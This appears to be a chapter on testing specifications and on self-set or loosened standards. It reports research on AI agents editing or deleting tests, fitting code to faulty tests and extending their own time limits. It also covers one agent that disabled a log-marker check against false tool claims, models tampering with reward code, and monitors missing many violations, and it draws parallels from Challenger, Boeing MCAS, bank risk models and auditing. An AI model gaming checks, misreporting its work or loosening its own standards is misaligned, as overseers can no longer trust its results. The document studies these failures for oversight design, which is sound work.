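Most overseers have no archive of failed programs. They could ask the model for wrong outputs, but the agent that miscounted hotel nights would list the correct answer as wrong, and its faulty specification would reject it.

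### Planting faults in the program

A *mutation check* tests a specification by altering the program rather than its outputs. The tester makes many copies of a correct program, changes one detail in each, and runs the checker on every copy against the original specification. Reversing the comparison in the largest-number function should make the proof fail. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not rule out that fault. Agarwal and colleagues describe earlier work that judged specifications by how many such faulty programs they rejected.

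A copy may survive because the change made no difference. If the function replaces its current best whenever it finds a larger number, changing "larger" to "larger or equal" leaves every result the same. A proof may also fail for a reason unrelated to the specification. Proofs about loops depend on invariants written for the original code, and these may not fit a changed loop even if the new program still meets the postcondition. Counting every failed proof as a caught fault would therefore overestimate the specification's strength.

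The check also depends on the original program being correct. If the program returns the number with the largest absolute value, and the specification requires exactly that, the specification may reject every planted fault, but it would also reject the program the overseer wanted.

### Replacing the goal

Another test is to replace the postcondition with something that cannot be true, such as 0 = 1, while leaving the program and the precondition unchanged. The checker should now reject the program. If it accepts, the proof does not depend on the program returning a correct result. The precondition may contradict itself, or the code may contain an instruction to assume a falsehood. If the checker does not require programs to finish, a program that runs forever would also pass, because it never returns a result that could violate the postcondition.

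This test replaces the postcondition with 0 = 1 and checks that the proof fails. It does not require knowing what the overseer wanted, so it is easy to automate, but for the same reason it finds only the most extreme cases. If the postcondition is "not negative", a function that returns 0 satisfies it, and the proof fails as it should when 0 = 1 is substituted, so the test detects no problem. The test also misses a precondition that allows only lists with one item, because such lists exist and no program can make 0 equal 1 for them.

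### Comparing with a reference

If somebody else has written a trusted specification for the same task, the checker can compare the two directly. Yan and colleagues used two conditions. Write Pre and Post for the reference, and Pre′ and Post′ for the model's version. Then:

1. Pre implies Pre′, so the model's version covers at least the inputs that the reference covers.
2. For inputs that satisfy Pre, Post′ implies Post, so it promises at least as much about the output.

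If both conditions hold in general, any program that meets the model's specification also meets the reference. Necula hoped this comparison would let untrusted users define their own safety policies. The specification "not negative" fails the second condition, because 0 is not negative but is not the largest number in [5, 3, 7].

The comparison covers every input, which no list of wrong outputs can do. But an overseer who has a trusted reference could use it as the standard, so the method is mainly useful for training and testing models. References also take a long time to write. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 entry-level programs. For their own training, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the references, and the comparison cannot reveal a fault in the reference. It may also reject a good specification because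 the prover fails to find a proof that exists.

Even a specification that does well in such a comparison can accept an incorrect program. For the grid with the princess, the model trained with the reference comparison wrote two postconditions. The first requires that the grid contain no princess if both returned coordinates are −1. The second requires that the returned square contain her if neither coordinate is −1. Yan and colleagues present this specification as strictly stronger than the reference. But neither postcondition applies when exactly one coordinate is −1, so a program that returned (−1, 0) for every grid would satisfy both. The comparison may not have revealed this because the researchers ran it inside the original program, which perhaps never returns such a pair.

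## Loosening a standard and correcting it

When an agent's work fails an existing standard, the agent may be able to change the standard instead of the work. Suppose a colleague has written two tests for a function that returns the largest number in a list, one on [5, 3, 7] and one on [−9, −4]. The agent's function starts from 0 and keeps any larger number it finds, so it correctly returns 7 for the first list but wrongly returns 0 for the second. The agent can fix the function by making it start from the first item in the list, or it can delete the second test. Either way, it can truthfully report that all tests pass.

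Deleting the test is a relaxation. Apart from rewordings that leave the acceptance set as it was, a change from standard T to standard T′ can do one of three things:

- A *relaxation*, as defined earlier, enlarges the acceptance set.
- A *tightening* shrinks it. A(T′) contains only part of A(T).
- A *swap* does neither, because each standard accepts something that the other rejects. If a test expects 5 and somebody changes the expected value to 4, programs that return 5 now fail and programs that return 4 now pass.

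The table gives an example of each common way to loosen a standard.

| Form | Old standard | New standard | Work that now passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | A translation scores at least 90 out of 100 | At least 80 | A translation that scores 84 |
| New exception | The function is right for every list of numbers | Right for every list that contains a positive number | A function that returns 0 for [−9, −4] |
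| Deleted test | Tests on [5, 3, 7] and [−9, −4] | Test on [5, 3, 7] only | The same function |
| Longer time limit | The program sorts a million records in 2 seconds | In 10 seconds | A program that takes 7 seconds |
| Easier test case | The function returns 7 for [5, 7, 3] | It returns 7 for [7, 5, 3] | A function that always returns the first item |

The last example is strictly a swap, because a function that always returned the middle item would have passed the old test but would fail the new one. Hardly anyone would write that function by mistake, but a function that never gets past the first item is a plausible error. In practice, the overseer needs to know whether a change would let through more of the bad work she is likely to receive, and how much more. She can't learn this from the number of tests, and even a rule against visibly weaker tests didn't help most of the Atari agents.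 A proposer may also leave every rule unchanged and reclassify its proposal so that an easier rule applies.

The smallest relaxation that lets a failed proposal P through is an exception for P alone, so that A(T′) = A(T) ∪ {P}. Institutions often call this a waiver. The standard stays just as strict for every other proposal, but P's pass is no longer evidence that P is good.

In the earlier worked example, 305 proposals failed the outside test, and only 35 of them, or about 11%, were good. Waiving the test for one of these without further evidence will therefore usually let in bad work. An overseer who sees the pass but doesn't know about the waiver will be 96% confident in a proposal that has an 11% chance of being good.

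### Tests that contradict the instructions

It is hard to count how often agents change or evade a standard, because a pass obtained this way can look like any other. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, dealt with this by giving agents tests that no program could pass while following the instructions. They had a language model alter the tests in existing programming tasks in one of two ways. It either changed a single expected value, so that, for example, the instructions imply f(2) = 4 but the test requires 5, or kept the correct test and added a contradictory one, so that the tests require both 4 and 5.

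The researchers told the agents to give the instructions priority over the tests, to stop if they found a faulty test, and not to modify any tests. An obedient agent would therefore fail every task, so the ideal pass rate is zero. The tasks were 349 bug fixes in real software projects, from the benchmark SWE-bench, and 103 self-contained contest problems from LiveCodeBench. For the bug fixes, the researchers also ran the altered tests on the original solution and on unchanged code, and dropped any task where either passed.

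On the bug-fixing tasks with one wrong expected value, GPT-5 passed 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Violations were far less common on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of those with one wrong value. Zhong and colleagues observe that more capable models generally had higher rates, but the two newer Claude models had lower rates than Sonnet 3.7. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may have different rates.

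Some agents passed by editing the tests. Others exploited a bad standard without changing it, by writing programs that gave each test whatever result it required. The researchers had a language model sort the passing runs on the contradictory bug-fixing tasks by method. By its classification, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passing runs, while GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, including editing the tests, each in more than 14% of theirs. Combining these shares with the pass rates suggests that Opus 4.1 edited the tests in about 40% of all the contradictory tasks, and GPT-5 in at least 7%. These are rough estimates, because the classification pooled runs from two set-ups.

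When the agents could read the tests but not change them, they could no longer edit the tests, but they could still fit a program to a faulty one. This restriction worked especially well for Opus 4.1, which had mostly edited the tests, and the agents did about as well on the original, solvable tasks as they had with full access. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate on the impossible tasks close to zero but also made the agents worse at the solvable ones, so being able to read a test evidently helps an agent do honest work as well as exploit the test.

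The wording of the instructions also affected pass rates. On the contest problems with contradictory tests, the researchers tried four versions, all of which forbade editing the tests. GPT-5 passed 92% of the problems under a loosely worded version and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. For o3, the rate fell from more than 85% to 33%. The effect was smaller on the bug-fixing tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average pass rate from 33% to 38% on the contradictory bug-fixing tasks and from 80% to 83% on the solvable versions.

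The agents took shortcuts that violated the instructions more often when the original version of the task was easy than when it was hard. The researchers suggest that even a shortcut may require understanding the code.

### Changes to time limits, logs and reward code

Agents have also changed standards other than tests. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that designs machine learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. The researchers limited how long each experiment could run. When an experiment took too long, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. It adds that the system ran with few safeguards, and it recommends strict isolation.

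A time limit protects the researchers' computing budget. It doesn't measure an experiment's quality, and a longer one may well be better science. If the system loosened its own time limit, the harm would be that it used other people's resources without asking.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports a change that did affect the quality of the work. The system produces coding agents that rewrite their own code, and it tests each new version. In one experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from claiming that they had run a tool, such as a test suite, when they had not. They placed markers in the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If an agent's own text contained these markers, it was imitating a tool's output. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

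One agent got the perfect score of 2.0 after only two rounds of changes. It had replaced the markers with a different log format, so the check could no longer detect false claims. An agent that had made real progress on the problem scored 1.67, so an overseer who picked the highest score would have chosen the agent that disabled the check. A comment in the new code describes the change as a move to a structured format, which sounds like ordinary tidying. The agent could not see the checking code, so it may not have understood what the change would do. It did, however, have instructions to leave the markers alone. The researchers report that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the checking code, but they give no rates.

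In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded misbehaviour, beginning with flattery. Some of these models later edited the program that computed their own reward, which they had never been trained to do. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues gave similar tasks to OpenAI models without that training. One task gave the model an incentive to edit a checklist to make it look as if it had done research it had not done. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 single attempts. When it could see its reward, reflect and try again, it did so in 2% of runs, and the rate for the most affected model reached 97%.

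These figures have limited relevance to loosened standards, because ticking off unfinished work is a false report that leaves the standard unchanged. Editing the reward program changes the standard, but neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini did this without extra training. After McKee-Reid and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on successful attempts at the easier tasks, which it had found by reflection, it edited the program in a few cases in two of three training runs. The tasks also gave the models no honest way to earn a high reward, which is unusual in real work.

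Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built them in *AI Finds A Way*. They argue that developers can rely less on ordinary constraints as systems become more capable. The accounts show that many kinds of systems exploit badly specified goals, but not how often, because researchers rarely report cases where a system respected a limit. The mixed results for the Claude models in *ImpossibleBench* also suggest that greater capability need not mean more violations.

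### Standards that need to change

A ban on changing standards would prevent people from fixing bad ones. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which a neural network learned to control the magnets in a fusion reactor. The network kept the plasma stable, which was its goal, but it used coils meant for another purpose and put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists feared the machine would break and asked the team not to do this again. The team then barred the network from using those coils and retrained it successfully. This change tightened the standard because it excluded some ways of stabilising the plasma that had been allowed. Nobody had written the rule down earlier because any engineer would have known it.

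Sometimes the system itself notices the mistake. *The AI Scientist* reports that one of its templates had, by mistake, not created a folder for the results, and that every run that produced a paper had found and fixed the problem. The same freedom to edit its surroundings let the system make this repair and extend its time limits.

People also discover what they want by looking at examples. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that helps developers write checks for language model output. A model suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and then writes several possible checks for each criterion. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool picks the checks that best match these marks. Nine professionals who work with language models tried the tool on a task adapted from a real application.

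The researchers noticed that these people needed criteria to judge the outputs, but judging the outputs also changed their criteria. They call this *criteria drift*. Even participants who had marked some outputs before choosing criteria revised the criteria as they saw more, and some went back and changed their earlier marks. Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot settle all their criteria before judging any output. The study had only nine participants and one task, so it does not show how common this is, but the experience is familiar. A hotel manager may limit replies to guests to 100 words, then read an excellent 140-word reply to a guest who had asked four questions. She may reasonably decide that the limit was a mistake.

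Models can sometimes find faults in a standard too. Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*, planted faults in scoring guides for creative writing. Each faulty guide promised a perfect score for any text that contained a certain irrelevant word. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes a text, following the faulty guide.
2. It explains why its text is good according to that guide.
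3. It rewrites the guide, with the text and the explanation in view.
4. It writes a new text using only the task and the rewritten guide.

The table shows how often each model's text contained the irrelevant word. The last column is for the simpler approach of just telling the model not to exploit the guide.

| Model | First text | After rewriting the guide | Told not to exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
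| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 0% | 35% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 0% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 71% | 8% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 8% | 19% |
| Mistral Small | 57% | 0% | 50% |

A judge model also scored the texts against the original guide, without the planted fault. The new texts scored higher than the first ones for four of the models and the same for Mistral Small. In a similar experiment with two coding agents, Gallego planted a false hint that every piece of writing should end with a question. The agents followed it in 69% of cases at first and in none after they rewrote their instructions, but each agent had only eight tasks.

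The models could have loosened the guides, but they tightened them, at least with respect to the planted fault, by removing the irrelevant word that had been an extra way to get full marks. They had little to gain from an easier guide, because they threw away the first text and an outside judge scored the new one against the original. The faults were also easy to spot, unlike a misunderstanding that the model shares, because a strange word that guarantees a perfect score looks out of place in any scoring guide.

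### How to recognise a correction

Whether a relaxation is a correction depends on the work it newly admits, which is everything in A(T′) that is not in A(T). If that work is mostly good, the old standard was too strict. An overseer can rarely examine all of it, but she can look for three signs:

1. The reason for the change holds without reference to the pending proposal.
2. Someone other than the proposer decides.
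3. Somebody judges earlier proposals again under the new standard.

Suppose a translation scores 84 against a threshold of 90, and the translator asks for the threshold to be lowered to 80. If she says "The client needs it tomorrow," she gives a reason to accept this translation whatever its quality, but doesn't show that 90 was the wrong threshold. If she says "The scoring program deducts ten points for British spelling, which our clients want," her reason would apply to many translations. She noticed the problem only because her own work failed, but that doesn't matter, since people usually discover faulty standards through failures.

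Judging earlier proposals again provides evidence about that reason. If the scoring program is at fault, many of the translations it rejected with scores in the 80s should turn out to be good. The agency can have somebody read ten of them. The translator didn't choose these ten, so they are a fairer test of the new threshold than the translation she wants to deliver. The reader has to judge the quality of the work, because recalculating the verdicts would only show that more translations pass, which is true of any relaxation. The re-reading might also show that the agency should repair the scoring program and leave the threshold at 90.

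These signs are better evidence of whether an overseer can rely on a changed standard than of whether the change was right. A change may be right even if its proposer acted alone, or bad even if an independent person approved it.

### The Challenger waivers

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the US president, found that a joint in the right-hand booster rocket had let hot gas escape past its rubber seals, known as O-rings.

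After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that gas had burned through the main O-ring in another kind of joint, at the nozzle, and damaged the backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then imposed a launch constraint, which meant that the problem was serious enough to justify not flying. But he waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. According to the commission, the senior managers who approved the final launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

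The reasons for the waivers pass the first test only in part. Engineers thought the ring had never sealed properly, and they introduced a more demanding leak check. That reason did not depend on any particular flight. But if it had been enough, NASA could have lifted the constraint permanently instead of waiving it six times. People were also reassured because earlier flights with damaged rings had returned safely. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving one round doesn't make the next any safer.

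The waivers clearly fail the second test. Mulloy's project supplied the boosters, and he both set the constraint and waived it, so the standard was self-set. The senior managers oversaw him and relied on his verdict without knowing how he had reached it. The commission criticised NASA for having no system that made all levels of management consider such waivers.

The waivers also fail the third test. Each covered one flight, so nobody had to apply a new rule to earlier flights. Challenger launched on an unusually cold morning. The commission found that a careful analysis of the whole flight history would have shown that O-ring damage was linked to low temperatures, and that neither NASA nor the booster's manufacturer had done one.

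Enforcing the constraint would have kept the shuttle on the ground, but it might not have prevented a later accident. The constraint arose from damage to a nozzle joint, whereas Challenger's failure was in a joint between two booster segments, so engineers could have fixed the nozzle joint and missed the other problem. Because this is a known disaster, it cannot show how often the three tests would also reject a harmless waiver.

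### An agent that finds a faulty test

The altered tests in *ImpossibleBench* are wrong, so an agent that changes one may be improving it. The conference submission of *ImpossibleBench* describes one such case. Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly fixed a bug in scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, but one test still failed. The test required that copying a certain kind of object produce a different object, whereas Python returns the same one. The agent worked this out and confirmed it with a separate script. It then reversed the test's requirement and reported the change in its final summary.

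The agent justified the change with a fact about Python that anyone could check and that didn't depend on whether its own fix was good. The change would probably also have held up if earlier work had been rechecked, since the project's original solution had failed the altered test and should pass the reversed one. Although the correction was sound, the agent was still setting its own standard, because it made the decision alone despite instructions to stop if it found a faulty test.

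Zhong and colleagues treat every pass as a violation of the task's specification, but here the program did what the specification required, and the agent's only violation was the forbidden edit. They don't report how many passes were like this one. The benchmark's rates are therefore a reasonable measure of how often agents broke the rules, but they may overstate how often agents delivered a wrong program.

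Even a correct repair that the agent openly reports is open to objection, because an overseer who reads only the agent's explanation may not be able to tell it from a bad one. In another task, Opus 4.1 had to fix the code that connects Django, a Python web framework, to MySQL databases, so that it used a new setting in place of an outdated one. The agent first wrote this correctly. When the altered test failed, it gave the outdated setting priority instead and explained this as backward compatibility. A second model checking for violations accepted the explanation. Across the bug-fixing tasks, such monitors detected 42% to 65% of the violations, compared with 86% to 89% on the simpler contest problems.

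An agent can instead leave the decision to a person. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for human review, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory bug-fixing tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The agents did only slightly worse on the solvable tasks. Opus 4.1 improved much less, so some models may also need to be prevented from editing the tests. The reviewer still has to work out whether the test or the program is wrong. In the scikit-learn case, that would have taken one short script.

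## Audit and self-certification in human institutions

A reviewer has to understand both a test and a program to decide which is at fault. Government regulators face the same difficulty with aircraft, banks and factories, because a firm usually knows far more about its product than they do. They often respond by letting the firm set part of its own standard or choose who checks its work.

Boeing and some German banks helped shape the standards they had to meet. In company audits and a system of pollution checks in India, outside bodies wrote the standards, and the problem was with the people who judged compliance.

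### How Boeing classified its own software

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes both flights in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Each time, a false sensor reading set off flight-control software called MCAS. Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the reading stayed high. On the Indonesian flight, it did so more than 20 times in six minutes.

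A reading from one sensor was enough to trigger MCAS. After the crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, reviewed the design and put the use of a single sensor first on its list of safety issues (FAA, 2021).

Under the FAA's guidance, a manufacturer sorts a system's possible failures into four classes: minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. The class determines what the equipment, the pilots' procedures and their training have to achieve. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. HeraldNet's *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system* explains that Boeing therefore had to show that the chance of such a failure was below 1 in 100,000, but did not carry out two more detailed analyses. One works backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and the other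 works forwards from each possible fault. The Indonesian accident report, quoted by AirInsight, also found that the class did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously.

Boeing helped decide how strict its own standard would be by deciding which of the FAA's four classes applied. It didn't change the classes, which the FAA had written, and it may well have believed that the class was right.

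Boeing had tested its classification in a flight simulator, where pilots had to recover after the tail moved as MCAS would move it. According to the NTSB, Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this movement. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake, which warns pilots of a stall, and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to deal with all of this at once and did not react as Boeing had assumed.

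In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the assumption that a pilot would notice the problem within one second and respond within three more. MCAS moved the tail by 0.27 degrees a second, so the tail would move about 1.08 degrees before the pilot stepped in, which should have been easy to correct. But MCAS could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, which took about nine seconds. The team found no studies that supported the four-second assumption, and several in which pilots took much longer.

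The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, so an independent engineer who followed the same guidance might have chosen the same class.

It is also unclear whether a stricter class would have changed the design. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a post on an aviation blog, argues that the hazardous class would have required a second channel, so that one fault could not have triggered MCAS. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review shows that Boeing's analysis treated an MCAS failure as hazardous in less common flight conditions, and the design still relied on a single sensor.

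The chance of a hazardous failure must be no more than 1 in 10 million. In its calculation, Boeing took credit for the fact that the aircraft would rarely be in those conditions, and put the chance of this at 1 in 1,000. The system itself could then fail with a chance of 1 in 10,000:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷.

This is ten times more lenient than the 1 in 100,000 that the major class already required in normal flight, so on these figures the hazardous class added nothing. The review team objected that this was not a standard approach. In its view, the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant to help choose flight tests. A firm can therefore still loosen the standard if the regulator sets the class but lets the firm choose the calculation.

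Boeing's safety assessment formally needed the FAA's acceptance. But US law lets the FAA authorise a company's employees to approve work on its behalf, and Boeing's unit for this had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, 24 of them engineers. At first, the FAA let the Boeing unit accept about 40% of the plans for certifying the 737 MAX, and it delegated more as the project went on. It originally kept the job of accepting the safety documents on MCAS, but later delegated that too.

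The FAA also saw little of the reasoning behind the hazard class. Boeing gave it a summary of the hazard assessment, too late for the FAA to influence the design, and kept important assumptions in internal papers. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, it did not update some certification documents to include the change.

Boeing made the aircraft and drafted its hazard class, and Boeing employees shared the authority to approve the class and judge the result. These employees legally represented the FAA, so the class does not quite fit the definition of a self-set standard. It comes close, because they still worked for Boeing and the review team found signs of undue pressure on them. Where FAA staff made the decisions themselves, they knew little about what the standard would allow.

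The team believes that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. If FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would have noticed that it used the tail in a new way and would likely have asked for further analysis, which the team thinks would have revealed how the tail could overpower the control surface that pilots use to raise the nose. That is plausible, but the FAA's doubtful guidance on reaction times would still have been in force. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) notes that both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with FAA rules. If they are right, the rules were too weak to keep the aircraft out of service.

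### Delegation since the crashes

In 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production quality problems. Issuing the certificate is the last stage of production and confirms that a finished aircraft is safe to operate. This step applies an existing standard to one aircraft, whereas assigning a hazard class helps determine the standard for the whole design.

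The FAA has since returned, in stages, Boeing's power to issue certificates. In May 2022, it renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years instead of the five Boeing had asked for, as Air Freight News reports, and in 2025 it granted another three. In September 2025, the FAA (2025) announced that it and Boeing would issue certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) then compared eight months of results and found similar production quality whichever of the two had issued the certificates. Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has again been able to issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

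Alternating weeks between two judges is a sensible way to compare them, because both see aircraft from the same production lines. But the announcement gives no figures, and Boeing's staff knew the FAA was watching, so they may have been more careful than usual. The comparison also concerned finished aircraft, so it is not evidence about how well Boeing classifies hazards.

The FAA has meanwhile delegated more in other areas. The NBAA (2025), which represents US business aviation, reports that a revised order lets authorised companies do some of the certification of airmen, a group that includes pilots.

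### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank has to finance part of its lending with its owners' money, known as capital, so that it can absorb losses when borrowers default. Under the older international rules, Basel I, a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a very safe company as for a loan to a struggling one. The next set of rules, Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. The regulators' formula turns that estimate into a *risk weight*. The bank multiplies the loan by this weight and holds at least 8% of the result as capital.

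Suppose a bank has €100 million in corporate loans with a maturity of two and a half years, and expects to lose 45% of any loan that defaults. If it estimates the chance of default within a year at 2%, the Basel II formula gives a risk weight of about 115%, and the bank needs €9.2 million in capital. If it estimates the chance at 1%, the risk weight falls to 92% and the capital to €7.4 million. The lower estimate reduces the required capital by almost a fifth, whether or not the loans are safer.

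The bank makes the loans and supplies the risk estimates used to set its capital requirement. The requirement is only partly self-set, because regulators write the formula and supervisors must approve the bank's model before the bank can use it. But supervisors don't approve each estimate the model produces, and a bank that supplies too low an estimate gets an easier requirement. In Necula's proof-carrying code, by contrast, a producer that makes a false statement is left without a proof.

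*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses data on individual loans to examine how German banks used this freedom. Banks could choose between the model-based approach and the traditional one. Those that chose the models introduced them in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under one approach with loans under the other. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and that banks with more to gain from underreporting did more of it.

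The 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' estimates, or five to ten more defaults than predicted for every 1,000 loans. Loans that banks made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates than loans under the traditional approach but significantly lower risk weights, so the banks held less capital against the riskier loans.

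Honest mistakes could explain part of the underreporting. The financial crisis began soon after the change, and a model built on calmer years would have predicted too few defaults. But the banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests to Behn and colleagues that the banks knew about the extra risk. An unexpected crisis also would not explain why underreporting was worse at the banks that gained more from it.

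The benefits went mainly to large banks. Their capital requirements fell, and they expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had not introduced the models.

### A floor under the estimates

In 2017, the Basel Committee, which agrees international banking rules, put a limit on how much capital banks can save by using their own models. A bank adds up its loans, each multiplied by its risk weight, in two ways. One total uses the weights from its own models, and the other uses the regulators' standard weights. The *output floor* then prevents the bank's own total from counting as less than 72.5% of the standard one:

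required capital = 8% × max(own total, 72.5% × standard total).

If the standard weight for the €100 million of loans is 100%, the floor is €72.5 million. The bank then needs at least €5.8 million in capital, whatever its models predict. The table continues the earlier example.

| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Risk weight | Capital without the floor | Capital with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
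| 2% | 115% | €9.2 million | €9.2 million |
| 1% | 92% | €7.4 million | €7.4 million |
| 0.25% | 49% | €4.0 million | €5.8 million |

The floor makes a very low estimate less profitable, but it doesn't affect a bank that reports a 1% chance of default when the true figure is 2%, because the resulting risk weight of 92% is still well above the floor. That error of one percentage point is the upper end of the range that Behn and colleagues found. In this example, the floor would apply only if the bank reported a chance of default below about 0.55%.

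The floor also applies to the bank's total, not to each kind of loan. Suppose the bank's models assign a weight of 50% to one €100 million group of loans and 95% to another of the same size, while the standard weight for both is 100%. The bank's total is €145 million, exactly 72.5% of the standard total of €200 million, so the floor adds no capital even though the models have halved the requirement for the first group.

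The floor also raises the capital requirement for a bank whose loans really are unusually safe. If its borrowers have a 0.25% chance of default, the bank has to hold €5.8 million when an accurate model would require €4.0 million. It could then replace some of these borrowers with riskier ones without needing more capital, until the requirement calculated by its model reached the floor. The floor applies even to accurate low estimates because supervisors can't always tell them from convenient ones.

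### Auditors who review their own work

Under an old legal maxim, nobody should be a judge in their own cause. The English judge Edward Coke relied on it in Dr Bonham's Case in 1610. The College of Physicians in London had fined and imprisoned Thomas Bonham for practising medicine without its licence, and was entitled to half of such fines. Coke held that the College could not be both judge and party.

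The maxim is about judging, so read literally, it would have allowed Boeing to choose a hazard class as long as FAA staff then judged the aircraft. Separation-of-duties rules in computer security divide up other powers too. But the maxim fits the audit of company accounts well, because neither the company nor the auditor writes the accounting standards.

A company prepares its accounts, and an auditor decides whether they meet the standards. Auditors may also sell other services, such as advice and valuations, to companies whose accounts they check. An auditor may then have to assess its own firm's work, which the international ethics code for accountants calls a *self-review threat*. According to *Provision of non-assurance services*, guidance from the English professional body ICAEW, a firm has to consider before advising a client whether its advice could affect the accounts on which it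 will give an opinion, and whether its auditors will evaluate or rely on judgments that the firm made.

Suppose an accounting firm values a client's office building at €40 million, unaware that the main tenant is about to leave. The client puts this figure in its accounts. A few months later, the firm audits the accounts, compares the figure with its own valuation and finds that they match. A different auditor might have asked to see the lease, but this firm is checking part of its own work and repeats the original mistake, as the agent's tests did in the hotel example.

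The code is stricter for public interest entities, which include companies listed on a stock exchange. *Non-Assurance Services* (2021), by staff of IESBA, the board that writes the code, records that the board added a general prohibition on self-review. APESB's *Exposure Draft 04/21* (2021), which proposed the same change for Australia, describes it as a ban on providing such a client with any non-assurance service that creates a self-review threat. Non-assurance services, such as bookkeeping, are those in which the accountant does not give an independent opinion.

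The best-known case of a compromised auditor is Arthur Andersen, which audited the US energy company Enron. Enron collapsed in 2001 after using a network of partnerships to hide debts and losses. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. A committee of Enron's board later reported that Andersen had also charged $5.7 million for advice on transactions with some of these partnerships.

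The clearest evidence that Andersen reviewed its own work is the $5.7 million Enron paid it for advice on transactions it also had to audit. Andersen stood to lose $27 million in fees for non-audit work if it upset Enron, but it also stood to lose the $25 million for the audit itself. One case isn't enough to tell which of these fees affected the audit, or whether Andersen would have done better without them.

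The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 201 bars the auditor of a listed company from selling that company eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping, valuation, internal audit and the design of financial information systems. It also lets the body that oversees auditors ban others. The auditor may still provide services such as tax advice if the audit committee of the company's board approves them in advance.

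Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act mainly prevents auditors from checking work they helped produce. It doesn't stop companies from paying for their own audits, which also gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when someone other than the audited plant picks and pays the auditor. Certain industrial plants there had to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. The government set the limits, and the plants did not judge their own compliance, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

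Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), report a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. About half of the plants went on hiring their own auditors. For the others, the experiment changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
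- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

By these figures, 41 of every 100 plants met the limit and 93 passed their audits. If all 41 were among the 93, a pass should have raised a regulator's confidence that a plant met the limit from 41% to only 44%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, as low as the one for agents' own tests in FeatureArc. In Gujarat, however, the problem was the auditors' false reports rather than the limit, so a stricter limit would only have led them to report lower numbers.

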